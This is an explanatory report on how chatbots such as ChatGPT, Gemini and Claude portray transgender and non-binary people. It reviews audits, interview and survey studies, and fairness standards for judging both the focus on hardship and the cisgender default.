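# Transgender and non-binary people in chatbot outputs: the focus on hardship and the cisgender default

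## How a chatbot comes to portray a person, and what the two complaints are

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer typed requests in ordinary language. People use them to write stories, character sketches, teaching examples and explanations, many of which include people. Two complaints recur about how chatbots handle transgender and non-binary people. One is that when a user asks for such a person, the text tends to be about the person's gender and the trouble it brings. The other is that such people hardly ever appear when the user doesn't mention gender.

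A cisgender person's gender matches the sex recorded at birth, as with a woman who was registered as a girl. A transgender person's gender differs from that record. A non-binary person's gender is not, or not only, man or woman. Some non-binary people call themselves transgender and some do not, which is why the two words are so often used together. These terms are fairly new ("cisgender" dates from 1994), and some of the people they describe object to them. They also don't determine a person's pronouns. Many non-binary people use "they", others use "he" or "she", and some use more than one set.

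### The two complaints

The first complaint is that when a user names a person's identity as transgender or non-binary, chatbots use marginalisation framing, which means they present the person mainly through the discrimination, distress or exclusion tied to their gender. The second is that transgender and non-binary people are absent when the user names no identity, because chatbots have a cisnormative default. This means they treat people as cisgender, and being cisgender as the unremarkable case, unless told otherwise.

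One small experiment illustrates both complaints. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, gave ChatGPT four requests: a story about a person buying a car, one about a person getting through college, one about "the experiences of a person", and a description of a person applying for jobs. They repeated the requests with "person" replaced by "man", "woman" and "non-binary person", and ran every version ten times, producing 40 texts for each term. Prompts that are identical except for the identity term are called paired prompts, and they let a researcher attribute a difference in the output to the change of term.

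The men in the resulting stories worried about unemployment and rejection emails, and the women about money and rejections. The most frequent difficulty for the non-binary characters was misgendering (being referred to with the wrong pronoun or gendered word), which came up 13 times. Their goals included advocating inclusion and expressing a true self, and even the car could symbolize a fluid identity. When the request used only the word "person", ChatGPT used "she" in 22 texts, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in three.

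"Resilience", a word that critics of these portrayals often single out, appeared 21 times for the non-binary characters and 27 times for the women, so the word alone doesn't distinguish the two groups. The characters differed in what they had to be resilient about. The requests were also not a neutral sample, because Gaba and colleagues designed them to draw out material about gender, and a request for "the experiences of a non-binary person" more or less asks for such material.

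The car example is a better test than the experiences example, and Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) give an even clearer one in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*. They asked for five storylines for a play about a transgender person called Alex, who uses "he", and all five were about his identity. When they repeated the request without the word "transgender", none of the plots centred on identity.

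A developer could fix one of these problems and leave the other unchanged, or make it worse. If a chatbot began adding transgender characters to ordinary stories but still wrote every one of them as a victim, it would leave transgender people out less often but produce more portrayals of hardship.

### How a chatbot writes a character

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large set of numbers that a developer has adjusted until it predicts text well. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains the process with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. After training on a great deal of text, it predicts likely continuations such as "right", "around" or "back". The model retains a record of which words tend to appear together, including which words tend to appear with "transgender".

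A second stage, post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant. People or other models compare sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the technical report that accompanied their release, Anthropic lists web text, other datasets and text generated by other models as training material. It also describes post-training meant to bring the model's behaviour into line with a written constitution, and crowd workers who select preferred answers. A chatbot's habits in portraying people could come from the training text, post-training, or both.

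When a request arrives, the model gives every possible next word a probability, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole story is the product of all those draws:

P(story | request) = P(word 1 | request) × P(word 2 | request, word 1) × …

Each word the chatbot draws affects which words it is likely to draw later. If a story opens with a car dealer getting Alex's pronoun wrong, the rest of the story will probably deal with it. Because chance plays a part in each draw, the same request sent twice can produce two different stories.

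This is why a single screenshot proves little. Suppose a chatbot puts discrimination at the centre of 60% of its stories about transgender people. Someone who asks for one story has a 40% chance of getting a different kind, but someone who asks a hundred times, in a new conversation each time, will usually get between 50 and 70 stories centred on discrimination.

It takes many stories to tell whether a chatbot is leaving out a rare kind of character. Suppose that one person in a hundred is transgender and that a chatbot's characters match that share. A batch of a hundred stories would still have a 37% chance of containing no transgender character (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and it takes about three hundred stories to bring that chance down to 5%. So a sample big enough to settle the complaint about hardship can be far too small to settle the complaint about absence.

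A model's tendency across many samples also may not match the world, or even the facts the model has learned. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number between 1 and 100. It answered 42 in 78% of calls. They then told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and all 200 calls returned A. Yet when they asked the same model to describe that distribution in one answer, it correctly gave 70 and 30. In the three model families where they could compare versions, the tuned model sampled less accurately than the untuned one.

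Jang and colleagues worked with numbers, letters and survey answers, so it is only a reasonable guess that their result applies to fiction. If it does, a chatbot could correctly state what share of adults is transgender and still never write a transgender character unless asked. A chatbot's output is also an unreliable guide to the proportions in its training text. A character type that appears in 95% of the stories may have been only the most common type in that text, with tuning then removing most of the others.

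### Harm in one text and harm across many

Both complaints are about representational harm, the term researchers use for damage that lies in how people are portrayed. They use allocational harm for losses such as a job or a loan. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) define representational harm in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* as representing or referring to someone "in a negative, stereotypical, denigrating, or unfair way" on the basis of their identity.

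That definition depends heavily on the word "unfair". Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, try to be more exact by dividing the behaviour into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. Demeaning, in their sense, lowers a group by setting it apart as lesser or deviant. Stereotyping presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike everyone else, and treats the shared trait as a sign of genuine membership. Stereotypes can be flattering. One of their examples is "inspiration porn", disability activists' term for stories that present a person as inspiring simply for living as they are. A series of non-binary characters who all inspire through their resilience would fit that description fairly well. Erasure presents the social world as simpler than it is, and Corvi and colleagues note that it is especially hard to identify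 because it is often an omission. Marginalisation framing belongs mostly under stereotyping, and the cisnormative default under erasure.

They also distinguish the behaviour, which is the text a chatbot produces, from its effect. The harm, on their account, is that the text entrenches an unjust social ranking. Tests of chatbots measure the text, so counting stories cannot show whether someone who reads forty of them comes to think differently of a non-binary colleague.

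Some harms are visible in a single output. For example, a manager might tell a chatbot that Sam is non-binary and uses "they", ask for a reference letter, and receive one that calls Sam "she" throughout. A distributional harm is visible only across many outputs, even if none of them is wrong by itself. A publisher might order a hundred stories about transgender bakers and find that ninety center on a parent's rejection. Any of the ninety might be truthful and even good, and an editor who read only that one would have no reason to object.

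The two kinds call for different measurements. Rauh and colleagues suggest that it makes sense to aim for fewer faults like the one in Sam's letter. A distributional harm, however, usually shows up in a comparison between groups, and there may be no bad story to delete. Measuring it requires deciding what mix of stories would be acceptable. Ungless and colleagues leave that decision to whoever runs the test, who might choose a mix that follows a country's population figures or one that makes every outcome equally likely.

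### Why nobody writes "a cisgender man bought a car"

Most readers of "A man bought a car" would picture a cisgender man, yet "A cisgender man bought a car" sounds odd. A marked category is one that speakers name because it departs from what listeners assume. Linguists took the idea from grammar, where an English plural usually has an ending and the singular has none. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) credits the linguist Waugh with extending it to gender and race in 1982, and bases a test of language models on it.

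Researchers asked GPT-4 for first-person descriptions of people of various races and genders. In one response, a white man mentions that his pale skin reddens in the sun if he is careless with sunscreen. In another, a Middle Eastern non-binary person says, "I am neither a man nor a woman, but a fluid creation". Both prompts specified a race and a gender, but only the non-binary person discusses their gender.

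Two examples prove nothing, for the reasons above, but a larger test supports the same conclusion. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) drew 100 responses to each prompt from five openly available models. They counted the words that were significantly more common for a given group than for a reference group, which for gender was men. Self-descriptions by non-binary characters generally had the most such words. These self-descriptions also varied least in meaning.

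The best defence of the chatbot is based on markedness. People mostly mention that someone is transgender when it is relevant, so a user who includes the word in a request has arguably hinted that it matters, and a human novelist given the same request might write accordingly. "Non-binary person" and "man" are then not quite a fair comparison, and Rauh and colleagues warn that markedness affects any measurement that works by swapping identity terms. This defence is plausible for one or two of Alex's storylines, but less so for all five. A partial remedy is to include prompts that specify "cisgender", even though they sound strange, and Ungless and colleagues used such prompts in a later part of their work.

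It is difficult to count who appears by default, because a story may not show whether a character is transgender. If a story about a transgender woman buying a car never mentions her history, every reader will take her for a cisgender woman. Similarly, "she" and "he" in the stories of Gaba and colleagues show only the characters' pronouns, and readers have to assume the rest. Researchers can count only the transgender characters whom the text marks in some way, but the other complaint is about too much marking. Even stating a character's pronouns can be a form of marking. In their first trials with ChatGPT and Gemini, Ungless and colleagues noticed that the chatbots did this only when the request involved a transgender or non-binary person.

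### What an audit does

An audit is a planned test of a system's outputs against a stated standard, with fixed requests, many repetitions and written rules for classifying the outputs. The auditor starts with the complaints of the people portrayed to learn what to look for. Ungless and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of harms this way. The auditor then chooses a standard, because no one can judge whether outputs contain "too much hardship" without first deciding how much would be fair. Next, the auditor asks for stories, using some requests that name the identity and others that name no gender, and asks factual questions about transgender people. If these tests reveal a problem, the auditor looks for causes, changes the prompt or the model, and runs the same tests again.

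Such audits rely heavily on stories, even when fiction is not their particular focus. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of gender in AI-written animal stories, offers a reason: writing a story requires a chatbot to fill in the details of a world, which exposes assumptions that may stay hidden in a narrower task such as reviewing a job application.

Language systems change faster than the research on them. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) surveyed 19 non-binary people familiar with AI, nearly all of them white. Misgendering was a common concern across the three language tasks they asked about. They then examined GloVe and BERT, which turn words into lists of numbers and were not designed to write stories.

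Cheng and colleagues collected their texts from GPT-3.5 in December 2022 and from GPT-4 in May 2023. Ungless and colleagues ran their first trials on Gemini Advanced and ChatGPT 4o mini. Developers have since replaced these models and released newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A percentage from an old audit applies only to the model tested and the date of the test, and a newer model may do better or worse. The prompts and counting rules remain useful because anyone can apply them to a new model. With openly available models, such as those that Lutz and colleagues tested, researchers can also rerun the old model to check the original number.

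## What transgender and non-binary people say is wrong

The most detailed record of the complaints comes from two studies published in 2025. Gaba and colleagues showed 25 people, nine of them non-binary or transgender, ChatGPT's stories about cars, college and job applications, and interviewed them about their reactions. Ungless and colleagues built a catalogue of harms from a survey of transgender and non-binary Americans and five workshops with experts. Because the catalogue includes harms people expect or fear as well as harms they have experienced, it is broader than the interviews and harder to check.

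In the 2021 survey by Dev and colleagues, respondents objected that language models could not produce text that included non-binary people. Today's chatbots write such text on request, and people now object to how it portrays them.

### How readers took the ChatGPT stories

Gaba and colleagues interviewed eight cisgender women and eight cisgender men in addition to the nine non-binary or transgender participants. Participants were about 26 on average, and all of them used ChatGPT at least once a week. The stories came from the free version of ChatGPT 3.5 in February 2024. Each participant read responses to all four requests, and the character's gender varied from one to the next. They saw all versions of the job-application text side by side. The Zoom interviews averaged 65 minutes.

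The stories about non-binary characters frustrated the non-binary and transgender readers and angered some of them. One found the message condescending and paraphrased it as "I'm non-binary, but I'm as good as a man or a woman". Another, who made the harshest remarks in the study, was "definitely offended". This participant called one text "so cis-centric", meaning that it looked at the character from a cisgender person's position, and felt that it reduced the non-binary character to "an object of struggle". A milder critic found the stories inauthentic and unintentionally funny, though "not necessarily offensive".

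One participant worried that if a plot depends on something that seems minor to outsiders, such as a car dealer's pronoun mistake, readers who aren't transgender might decide that transgender people are oversensitive. The story would then do harm even if the author meant it sympathetically. The worry is plausible, but nobody in the study tested whether readers react this way.

Many of the cisgender participants noticed the same thing in the texts. One man said the text focused far more on the character being non-binary than on buying the car, and another thought a young reader might conclude that life as a non-binary person has to be extremely tough. A woman said, "They're just non-binary, not a mythical creature". They disagreed more about how much it mattered. Two of the men saw nothing wrong with the stories and found them realistic or even a perfect storyline. Most of the women did not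 find them offensive, although some said they could not judge for non-binary people.

Misgendering and discrimination happen, so a story about them can be realistic. The two men have a point here, and the angrier readers didn't really answer it. But the critics disliked that ChatGPT kept writing about this part of a person's life, and a single realistic story doesn't show whether it did so too often.

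The women also disliked the stories about women, whose heroines they found hesitant and emotional. One of them summed up the pattern as independence for women and identity for non-binary people. ChatGPT 3.5 gave every gender a stock theme, which may explain part of what bothered the non-binary readers, though the non-binary theme was narrower and more painful than the others.

The interview format probably also encouraged criticism. After each text, the interviewer asked whether ChatGPT was making assumptions about gender and whether anyone could find the text offensive or harmful, questions that lead people to look for something to object to. The group was also small, with nine people, and the researchers had to find three of them through a paid recruitment site. Although the interviews are good evidence of what the objection is, they give little indication of how many transgender and non-binary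 people share it.

Some participants raised the other complaint, that transgender and non-binary characters are absent, without being asked about it. One said that ChatGPT "would never give a trans character unless explicitly asked for it". The same person assumed that Grace, the heroine of one of the stories about women, was cisgender, because otherwise "there'd be a more complicated story". Some non-binary and transgender readers were glad that the stories about an unspecified "person" were neutral, but three were offended by the lack of diversity.

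Gaba and colleagues also asked all participants to rate their trust in the model before and after the interview. They separated trust in its performance (competence and reliability) from trust in its morality (benevolence, openness and ethics). Non-binary and transgender participants trusted its performance more than its morality. They rated its performance significantly higher than the women did and its morality about the same, while the men were more trusting of both. The non-binary and transgender participants think the tool works and use it every week, so a general dislike of chatbots doesn't explain their objections. Trust fell across the sample after the interviews, but the researchers couldn't tell whether reflection caused the drop or participants were giving the answer they thought was wanted.

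### Writing for a cisgender audience

Ungless and colleagues ran five workshops with 20 experts, all transgender or non-binary people who worked in research, advocacy, services or similar fields. In three-hour online sessions, the experts listed ways a chatbot could respond badly and what might result. They started with a digital whiteboard that already had some of the researchers' examples on it, which may have steered them a little. The researchers, most of whom also belong to the community, then merged the lists into one taxonomy and added what they had learned from the survey.

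One branch of it, "centering cisgender perspectives", covers most of what this report has called marginalisation framing. The chatbot writes about transgender people as if explaining them to a cisgender reader. One survey respondent traced this to the training text, much of which other people wrote about transgender people, and added that even friendly writers try to make them "palatable". The branch has four items.

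The first complaint is that chatbots focus reductively on negative experiences. Two experts said that constant attention to dysphoria, the distress some people feel when their body or recorded sex doesn't match their gender, leaves no room for joy. Another agreed that the community's problems need discussing but also wanted "nice cute stories where trans folks aren't dying". One expert said that people who go to a chatbot to learn about transgender lives will come away with a list of deficits unless it also describes strengths.

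Sometimes the material about hardship is also false. Several experts mentioned the often repeated claim that transgender women of colour have a life expectancy of 35, which they considered a "ghost statistic". One imagined a transgender reader concluding from it that they could not have a long life. Ungless and colleagues classify the claim as misinformation.

A reductive focus on identity is a different fault from a focus on hardship, because the character may not suffer at all. For example, a non-binary baker in a cheerful story might explain the word "they" to every customer and think about gender while the dough rises, but show no interest in bread. One survey respondent asked for stories in which being transgender informs the plot without dictating it.

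The third item is a focus on transition, the process of changing things such as one's name, clothes, legal record or body to live in one's gender. For many people, this takes a few years. A chatbot that always sets its stories in those years leaves out the rest of transgender people's lives, including ordinary life in old age. Few survey respondents wanted transition to be the usual subject. The experts connected this focus to pathologisation, the treatment of being transgender as a medical condition. One pointed out that not every transgender or non-binary person experiences dysphoria, and another wanted chatbots to distinguish legal, social and medical transition.

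A story about someone who loses a job after coming out would fall under all three items. Keeping the items separate still matters, because a developer who removed only the suffering could end up with happy coming-out stories that are all still about gender.

### When praise is the problem

The last of the four items is inspiration porn. Ungless and colleagues use this term to mean presenting transgender and non-binary people as inspiring to everyone else for living despite their identity.

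Praising someone for succeeding despite being non-binary treats their gender as an obstacle. Suppose a chatbot writes that Sam's colleagues admire the courage it takes to come to work every day as a non-binary accountant. The compliment makes sense only if being non-binary is an affliction that would keep most people at home. A story in which the same colleagues make Sam miserable also treats gender as an affliction. In both stories, the reader is an onlooker who admires or pities Sam but doesn't learn whether Sam is good at accounting. The participant who heard "but I'm as good as a man or a woman" in ChatGPT's prose was objecting to this kind of praise.

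One expert said that other people's idea of her left her unable to "show up authentically or be imperfect". Another feared that transgender people who aren't always dazzling and triumphant would start to feel that they didn't belong to the community.

A story can reasonably call someone brave for organising a march under threat of arrest, since most readers would say the same of anyone who did it. They wouldn't say it of someone buying a car. Replacing pain with triumph wouldn't please everybody, because some of the people Gaba and colleagues interviewed also complained that ChatGPT gave every story an artificially positive outlook, which they found dismissive of real difficulties.

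### The same person every time

Ungless and colleagues use the term "binary gender default" for the tendency to leave non-binary people out of material about transgender people unless the user asks for them. One expert compared it to the way strangers look at a non-binary person and decide on "man" or "woman". This is a second default within the cisnormative one, so a chatbot that began to include only transgender men and women in its ordinary stories would still leave out non-binary people.

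The other complaint is that chatbots treat the community as a monolith, as if everyone in it were alike. Ungless and colleagues distinguish this from stereotyping, which repeats a simplified view that people already hold. For example, a chatbot that made every non-binary character a beekeeper would be presenting a monolith, even though non-binary people aren't stereotyped as beekeepers. Measuring how much the responses differ from one another would reveal this.

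In practice, the respondents mostly complained of sameness that does match a stereotype. Four said that transgender and non-binary characters tend to be white, and three of those four said white and thin. An expert who identifies as Two-Spirit, a term some Indigenous North Americans use for a gender role rooted in their cultures, objected to separating gender from culture and race. Others feared that chatbots would describe life outside the categories of man and woman as a recent Western invention. In their first trials, the researchers asked for imaginary users of a product and noticed that the transgender and non-binary ones were always young, typically under 30.

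A few respondents raised objections that changing the mix of characters could not resolve. One felt that anything a chatbot wrote about transgender life would "fall flat" because the chatbot has never lived that life. Another wanted clear labels on all creative work by AI, especially work about marginalised groups.

### How common and how urgent the complaint is

The survey by Ungless and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often people have these problems. The respondents were adults in the United States who were not cisgender, with quotas to ensure enough transgender women, transgender men, non-binary people and people of colour. Asked whether they had had any negative experience with a chatbot on transgender or non-binary topics, 13 said yes (12%), 31 were unsure (28%) and 66 said no (60%). These percentages are based on the 110 people who completed the first part of the survey, according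 to the detailed results in the appendix, although the main text gives the number of respondents as 120. The researchers described such experiences as relatively rare.

The figure is low partly because few people had been in a position to have such an experience. Of the 110 people, 24 had never knowingly used a chatbot or similar language AI, and only 31 had seen one produce anything on these topics. Most of those 31 agreed that the output used the language they preferred, and 14 found it supportive, but most also agreed that it contained common misconceptions and stereotypes. Some people evidently notice a stereotype without counting it as a bad experience.

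Users who see only their own few stories are also unlikely to notice a distributional harm. But the question covered every kind of bad experience, including misgendering and refusals to answer, so the share troubled specifically by a focus on hardship may be well under 12%. Much of the taxonomy is based on another part of the survey, which asked people to imagine what could go wrong and gave them a ChatGPT window to help them find examples. That is a reasonable way to list problems to test for, but it doesn't reliably show how often they happen.

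The experts also had to choose. Each of them picked the three behaviours that most needed attention, and Ungless and colleagues grouped the 13 behaviours with the highest priority into four pieces of advice for developers, in no particular order:

- make sure the model contradicts harmful statements from users
- include non-white, non-Western and otherwise diverse transgender and non-binary people
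- prevent misinformation, above all unsafe medical advice
- prevent political misuse, which includes repeating propaganda, pathologising transgender people and presenting their rights as a debate

The experts' list of urgent problems doesn't plainly include a focus on hardship or inspiration porn. The closest item is pathologisation, while the call for diverse characters bears on the portrayal of trans people as a monolith and, to some extent, on their absence. Each expert had only three choices, so it's understandable that they ranked dangerous advice about medicines above a gloomy short story, and this doesn't mean they thought the story was fine. Still, a developer who fixed only the focus on hardship and the cisgender default would leave most of the problems on the experts' list unaddressed.

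### Criticism from 2026

More recent criticism is mainly about answers to questions, and it is closer to the experts' priorities. QueerAF, a British LGBTQIA+ newsletter, ran an investigation with Chloe Turner, a researcher at Goldsmiths in London who studies disinformation about transgender people. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions drawn from a survey of readers. Parsons (2026) reports in *Revealed* that nearly all the answers contained some legal or medical term. Turner objects that such answers treat transgender life as a medical and legal matter and leave out "the knowledge of trans people themselves", which extends the complaint about cisgender perspectives from fiction to factual answers.

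This criticism is stronger for some questions than for others. An answer to "Why are some people transgender?", one of the questions asked, would be odd if it mentioned neither biology nor psychology. Parsons replies that being transgender is too rich for science to explain neatly. That may be true, but someone who asks for a cause will still expect to hear about research into causes. QueerAF's *In the 'room of one' that AI chats create* (2026) gives a better example. In it, Kyle Taylor, a founding member of the newsletter, writes that a user who asks what "non-binary" means might get a paragraph on the legal definition of biological sex.

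More than 180 readers had sent in questions and concerns, and Taylor admits that the answers were mostly "better than feared". His main worry is that they are private. One of Turner's test characters, an English mother called Maureen, asked Gemini about a school that required her transgender child to use either the toilets for the sex recorded at birth or a separate one. Gemini told her this was completely normal and suggested that she focus on making the arrangement practical instead of objecting to the rule. Other people could have disputed that advice publicly if a newspaper had printed it, but only Maureen sees it in a chat. Privacy also hides a skew in the stories chatbots write, because no user sees what the others receive. An outside audit can detect that skew, which individual complaints can't do.

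Open hostility doesn't seem to be the usual problem. For *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, researchers drew on their own knowledge of the transgender community to read two models' answers to real questions from Quora. They found pro-trans responses even to highly transphobic prompts, but also some highly transphobic answers. Northeastern Global News (2026) describes a study of 825 Quora questions. According to the researcher DeVito, the models in that study struggled as soon as a question became complex, especially when it concerned transgender medicine.

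GLAAD (2026), the American LGBTQ advocacy organisation, warns of training data that wrongly presents LGBTQ lives as "fringe" and equal rights as "controversial". QueerAF's *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026) argues that chatbots reduce a varied community to a "neutral middle". It quotes the anthropologist Mary L. Gray, who thinks better data would not be enough because the underlying question is "who gets to define the categories, goals, and acceptable mistakes".

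The broadest objection is to sorting people at all. In The Advocate's *Can queer and trans folks trust AI?*, published in early 2026, Oliver Haimson of the University of Michigan describes a national survey in which non-binary people held the most negative views of AI of any group. He suspects this is because being non-binary involves refusing categories, while AI works by putting things into them. The survey was about AI in general, including systems that employers and hospitals use on people without asking them, so it can't show what non-binary people think of a chatbot's characters. The nine people Gaba and colleagues interviewed were regular users with a fairly high opinion of ChatGPT's competence, but they still disliked its non-binary characters.

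## What a fair portrayal would be

An audit needs a standard, and transgender and non-binary people disagree about which one is fair. Ungless and colleagues asked them about this in the second part of their survey, which 104 of the original 110 respondents completed.

### What the survey respondents wanted

The researchers asked how often a chatbot should mention marginalisation (their examples were discrimination, poverty and homelessness) when writing about transgender and non-binary people, compared with anyone else. Equal rates got 47 votes, higher rates 41 and lower rates 16. The lead of equal over higher rates is too small to mean much. If 88 people chose by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would come up more than half the time. It is safer to conclude that few respondents wanted lower rates.

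Each option came with a sample reason, which may have affected the answers. Higher rates would "reflect real-world experiences", equal rates would separate the identities from marginalisation, and lower rates would encourage more positive portrayals. The question was also about mentioning hardship, not making it the plot. A novel could mention that its detective once lost a flat to a prejudiced landlord and still be about a murder. Someone could want more characters like that and still dislike a story in which buying a car turns into a dispute about pronouns. The 41 people who chose higher rates weren't necessarily defending the stories that angered the readers Gaba and colleagues interviewed.

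Respondents agreed much more about how often transgender and non-binary people should appear when a request names no identity. Eighty wanted chatbots to include them at the same rate as in the population, 22 wanted a higher rate and only two a lower one. Fifty-nine said transition should be the focus of a story less than half the time, and five said more than half. "Less than half" is a generous limit, since a chatbot that built 45% of its stories around transition would stay within it.

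The respondents were a varied group because of recruitment quotas, but they weren't a random sample. Their answers show what some of the people portrayed want, but a developer still has to decide how much weight to give those wishes against those of the product's other users.

### Matching the world or treating everyone alike

A request for a story doesn't specify whether the story should show the world as it is. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) separates three types of fairness test. Descriptive tests check facts, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation. Normative tests check judgements that depend on values, such as who should get a loan. Correlation tests look at associations, such as the jobs a model gives to men and to women when it finishes a sentence, without specifying whether the right answer reflects the world as it is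 or as it should be. The paper classes storytelling as a correlation task, which helps explain why the survey respondents could disagree about hardship without either side being confused.

The argument for matching measured hardship is that stories that never show it give a false picture if transgender people are poorer or more often homeless than others. Such stories may also make readers doubt people who report these experiences. The largest source of figures is the 2022 US Transgender Survey, which more than 92,000 people answered. Of the respondents, 34% were living in poverty and 30% had been homeless at some point. They volunteered, so these percentages may not hold for all transgender Americans. A writer matching the survey would also have to reflect that 94% of respondents who lived at least part of the time in a gender other than the one recorded at birth were more satisfied with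 their lives than before.

Such numbers are also hard to turn into a target for fiction. A lifetime homelessness rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of stories should mention homelessness. A story might cover only an afternoon at a car dealership, and most people who were once homeless wouldn't mention it there. The rate is a better guide for a life story, which covers the same period, or for a set of case studies for trainee social workers, which covers the same subject. So measured hardship is a workable standard for some requests and a poor one for others, including most of the everyday stories that prompted the complaints.

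Equal treatment avoids this problem because the auditor only has to compare two sets of stories, without a population survey. If misgendering or rejection dominates the stories about non-binary people and nothing similar dominates the stories about men, the chatbot fails. The test also reflects the common objection that transgender people are people first. But a chatbot could pass by making hardship dominate everyone's stories, or by ignoring differences that matter. For example, a teaching case about cervical screening should treat a transgender man differently from a cisgender man, because many transgender men have a cervix.

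Wang and colleagues argue that the field has relied too heavily on equal treatment. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 assumed a fair model would treat groups alike. They suggest this is partly because it is easy to swap one group for another in a prompt and see whether the answer changes. As examples of where this leads, they cite Claude's answer that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and Gemini's recommendation of Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

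They then wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer singles out one group, and in the other half it treats the groups the same. For example, a shop bans headwear, and the model has to say whether the shop could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. (It may refuse the cap, but US law generally requires it to accommodate the hijab.) Two scores summarise the results:

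difference awareness = correct answers that single out a group ÷ all questions where the groups should be treated differently

contextual awareness = correct answers that single out a group ÷ (those correct answers + answers that wrongly single out a group when both should be treated the same)

Suppose a model correctly singles out a group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly does so in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.75. Guessing would score about 0.33 on both.

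In late 2024 Wang and colleagues tested ten models that developers have since replaced with newer ones. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but rarely passed 0.75 on the new tests. Instructions to be unbiased usually lowered difference awareness further. One model correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation, but changed its answer to "neither sex" when the prompt asked it to be fair.

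*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a less pessimistic explanation, that models can often recognise the relevant difference but fall back on treating everyone alike when they have to spot it and decide what follows from it in a single step. Models did significantly better across four sets of tests when the researchers made them do the two steps separately. This explanation applies more to multiple-choice questions than to fiction, where the complaint is the opposite. In the stories about Alex or the non-binary car buyer, chatbots made far too much of a difference that hardly mattered. It would therefore be a mistake to tell a developer that models simply need either more or less awareness of group differences.

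Ungless and colleagues also reject strict equality as a goal. They want chatbots to handle transgender and non-binary topics in the most appropriate way, regardless of how they handle other topics. That is reasonable, but it is hard for an auditor to measure because somebody still has to decide what is appropriate.

### Writing against the stereotype

Some people would go further and have chatbots write more cheerful stories about transgender people than about others. If most of the transgender characters a reader has come across were victims, a story with an average amount of suffering won't correct their impression of transgender people, but a happy one might. Ungless and colleagues took this option from earlier research on gender in AI-written text, which calls the deliberate disruption of stereotypes "queering".

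Only 16 of the 104 respondents chose it, though, and the objections are fairly strong. A chatbot that avoids hardship on purpose may refuse to write the story a transgender user wants about their own bad year, or give it an unconvincing happy ending. It would also use fiction to change what people believe, which many readers would object to even if they liked the belief. And the argument depends on an effect on readers that the survey didn't measure.

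### How many transgender characters there should be

A population rate is the obvious standard for who appears by default, and most respondents chose it. The Williams Institute, a research centre at the UCLA School of Law, publishes the most widely used American estimates. *How Many Adults and Youth Identify as Transgender in the United States?* (2025) estimates that 2.8 million people aged 13 and over identify as transgender. According to Catholic News Agency's summary, that is 1% of the age group. The share is 0.8% among adults and 3.3% among those aged 13 to 17. Among transgender adults, roughly a third are women, a third men and a third non-binary.

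The overall figure is of little use without a specific setting. At these rates, an American school class of 30 teenagers would include one transgender pupil on average. If users asked for ten adult characters for a video game, about one list in 13 would include at least one transgender character. The estimates count only people who identify as transgender, so they miss non-binary people who don't use that word. An auditor who wants a combined rate for both groups would need a somewhat higher number.

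The Williams Institute estimates that three-quarters of transgender people aged 13 and over are under 35. A chatbot that matched the population would therefore make most transgender and non-binary characters fairly young, which complicates the complaint that chatbots make them too young. It would also include characters aged 35 and over, whom the chatbots left out in the first trials by Ungless and colleagues.

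Matching the population assumes that fiction should reflect reality, which it has never done very consistently. Detectives and murderers are far more common in novels than in any town. Someone who demands a population rate for transgender characters but not for detectives needs a reason to treat gender differently. The usual reason is that leaving out transgender characters harms real people, whereas leaving out detectives does not. That is a good reason, but it is about harm rather than accuracy, and it might equally support the higher rate that 22 respondents preferred.

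Official data on transgender people are also getting worse. The Williams Institute's *New estimate* relied on federal health surveys from 2021 to 2023. In it, Andrew R. Flores warned that removing questions about gender identity from those surveys would make it much harder to study transgender people's health and needs. The Institute's *Impact Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 360 questions about sexual orientation and gender identity that federal data collections have dropped since January 2025. The estimated share of adults who are transgender has stayed fairly steady since the Institute's 2016 estimate, so the current figure should be usable for a while. The youth figure could become outdated sooner, since the older estimates for teenagers used poorer data.

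### Doing only what the user asked

A chatbot could also leave the decision to the user. This avoids imposing anybody's view of gender, and it deals surprisingly well with the complaint about hardship. If someone asked for a story about a transgender man buying a car, a chatbot that took the request at face value would write about him buying the car, without adding a cruel dealer or a speech about identity.

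It does little about the absence of transgender and non-binary characters. When a user asks for ten video-game characters without describing them, the chatbot has to supply every detail, including gender. If it always makes them cisgender, that is still a choice, even though most users won't notice it. Wang and colleagues suggest offering alternatives in such cases, as Google Translate does when a Turkish sentence about a doctor doesn't specify a gender and English requires one. An expert in one of the workshops run by Ungless and colleagues similarly suggested that a chatbot could ask follow-up questions to work out with the user what transgender characters look like. That could work for a novelist developing a cast over several evenings, but asking about every character's gender history would be absurd when someone wants a quick bedtime story.

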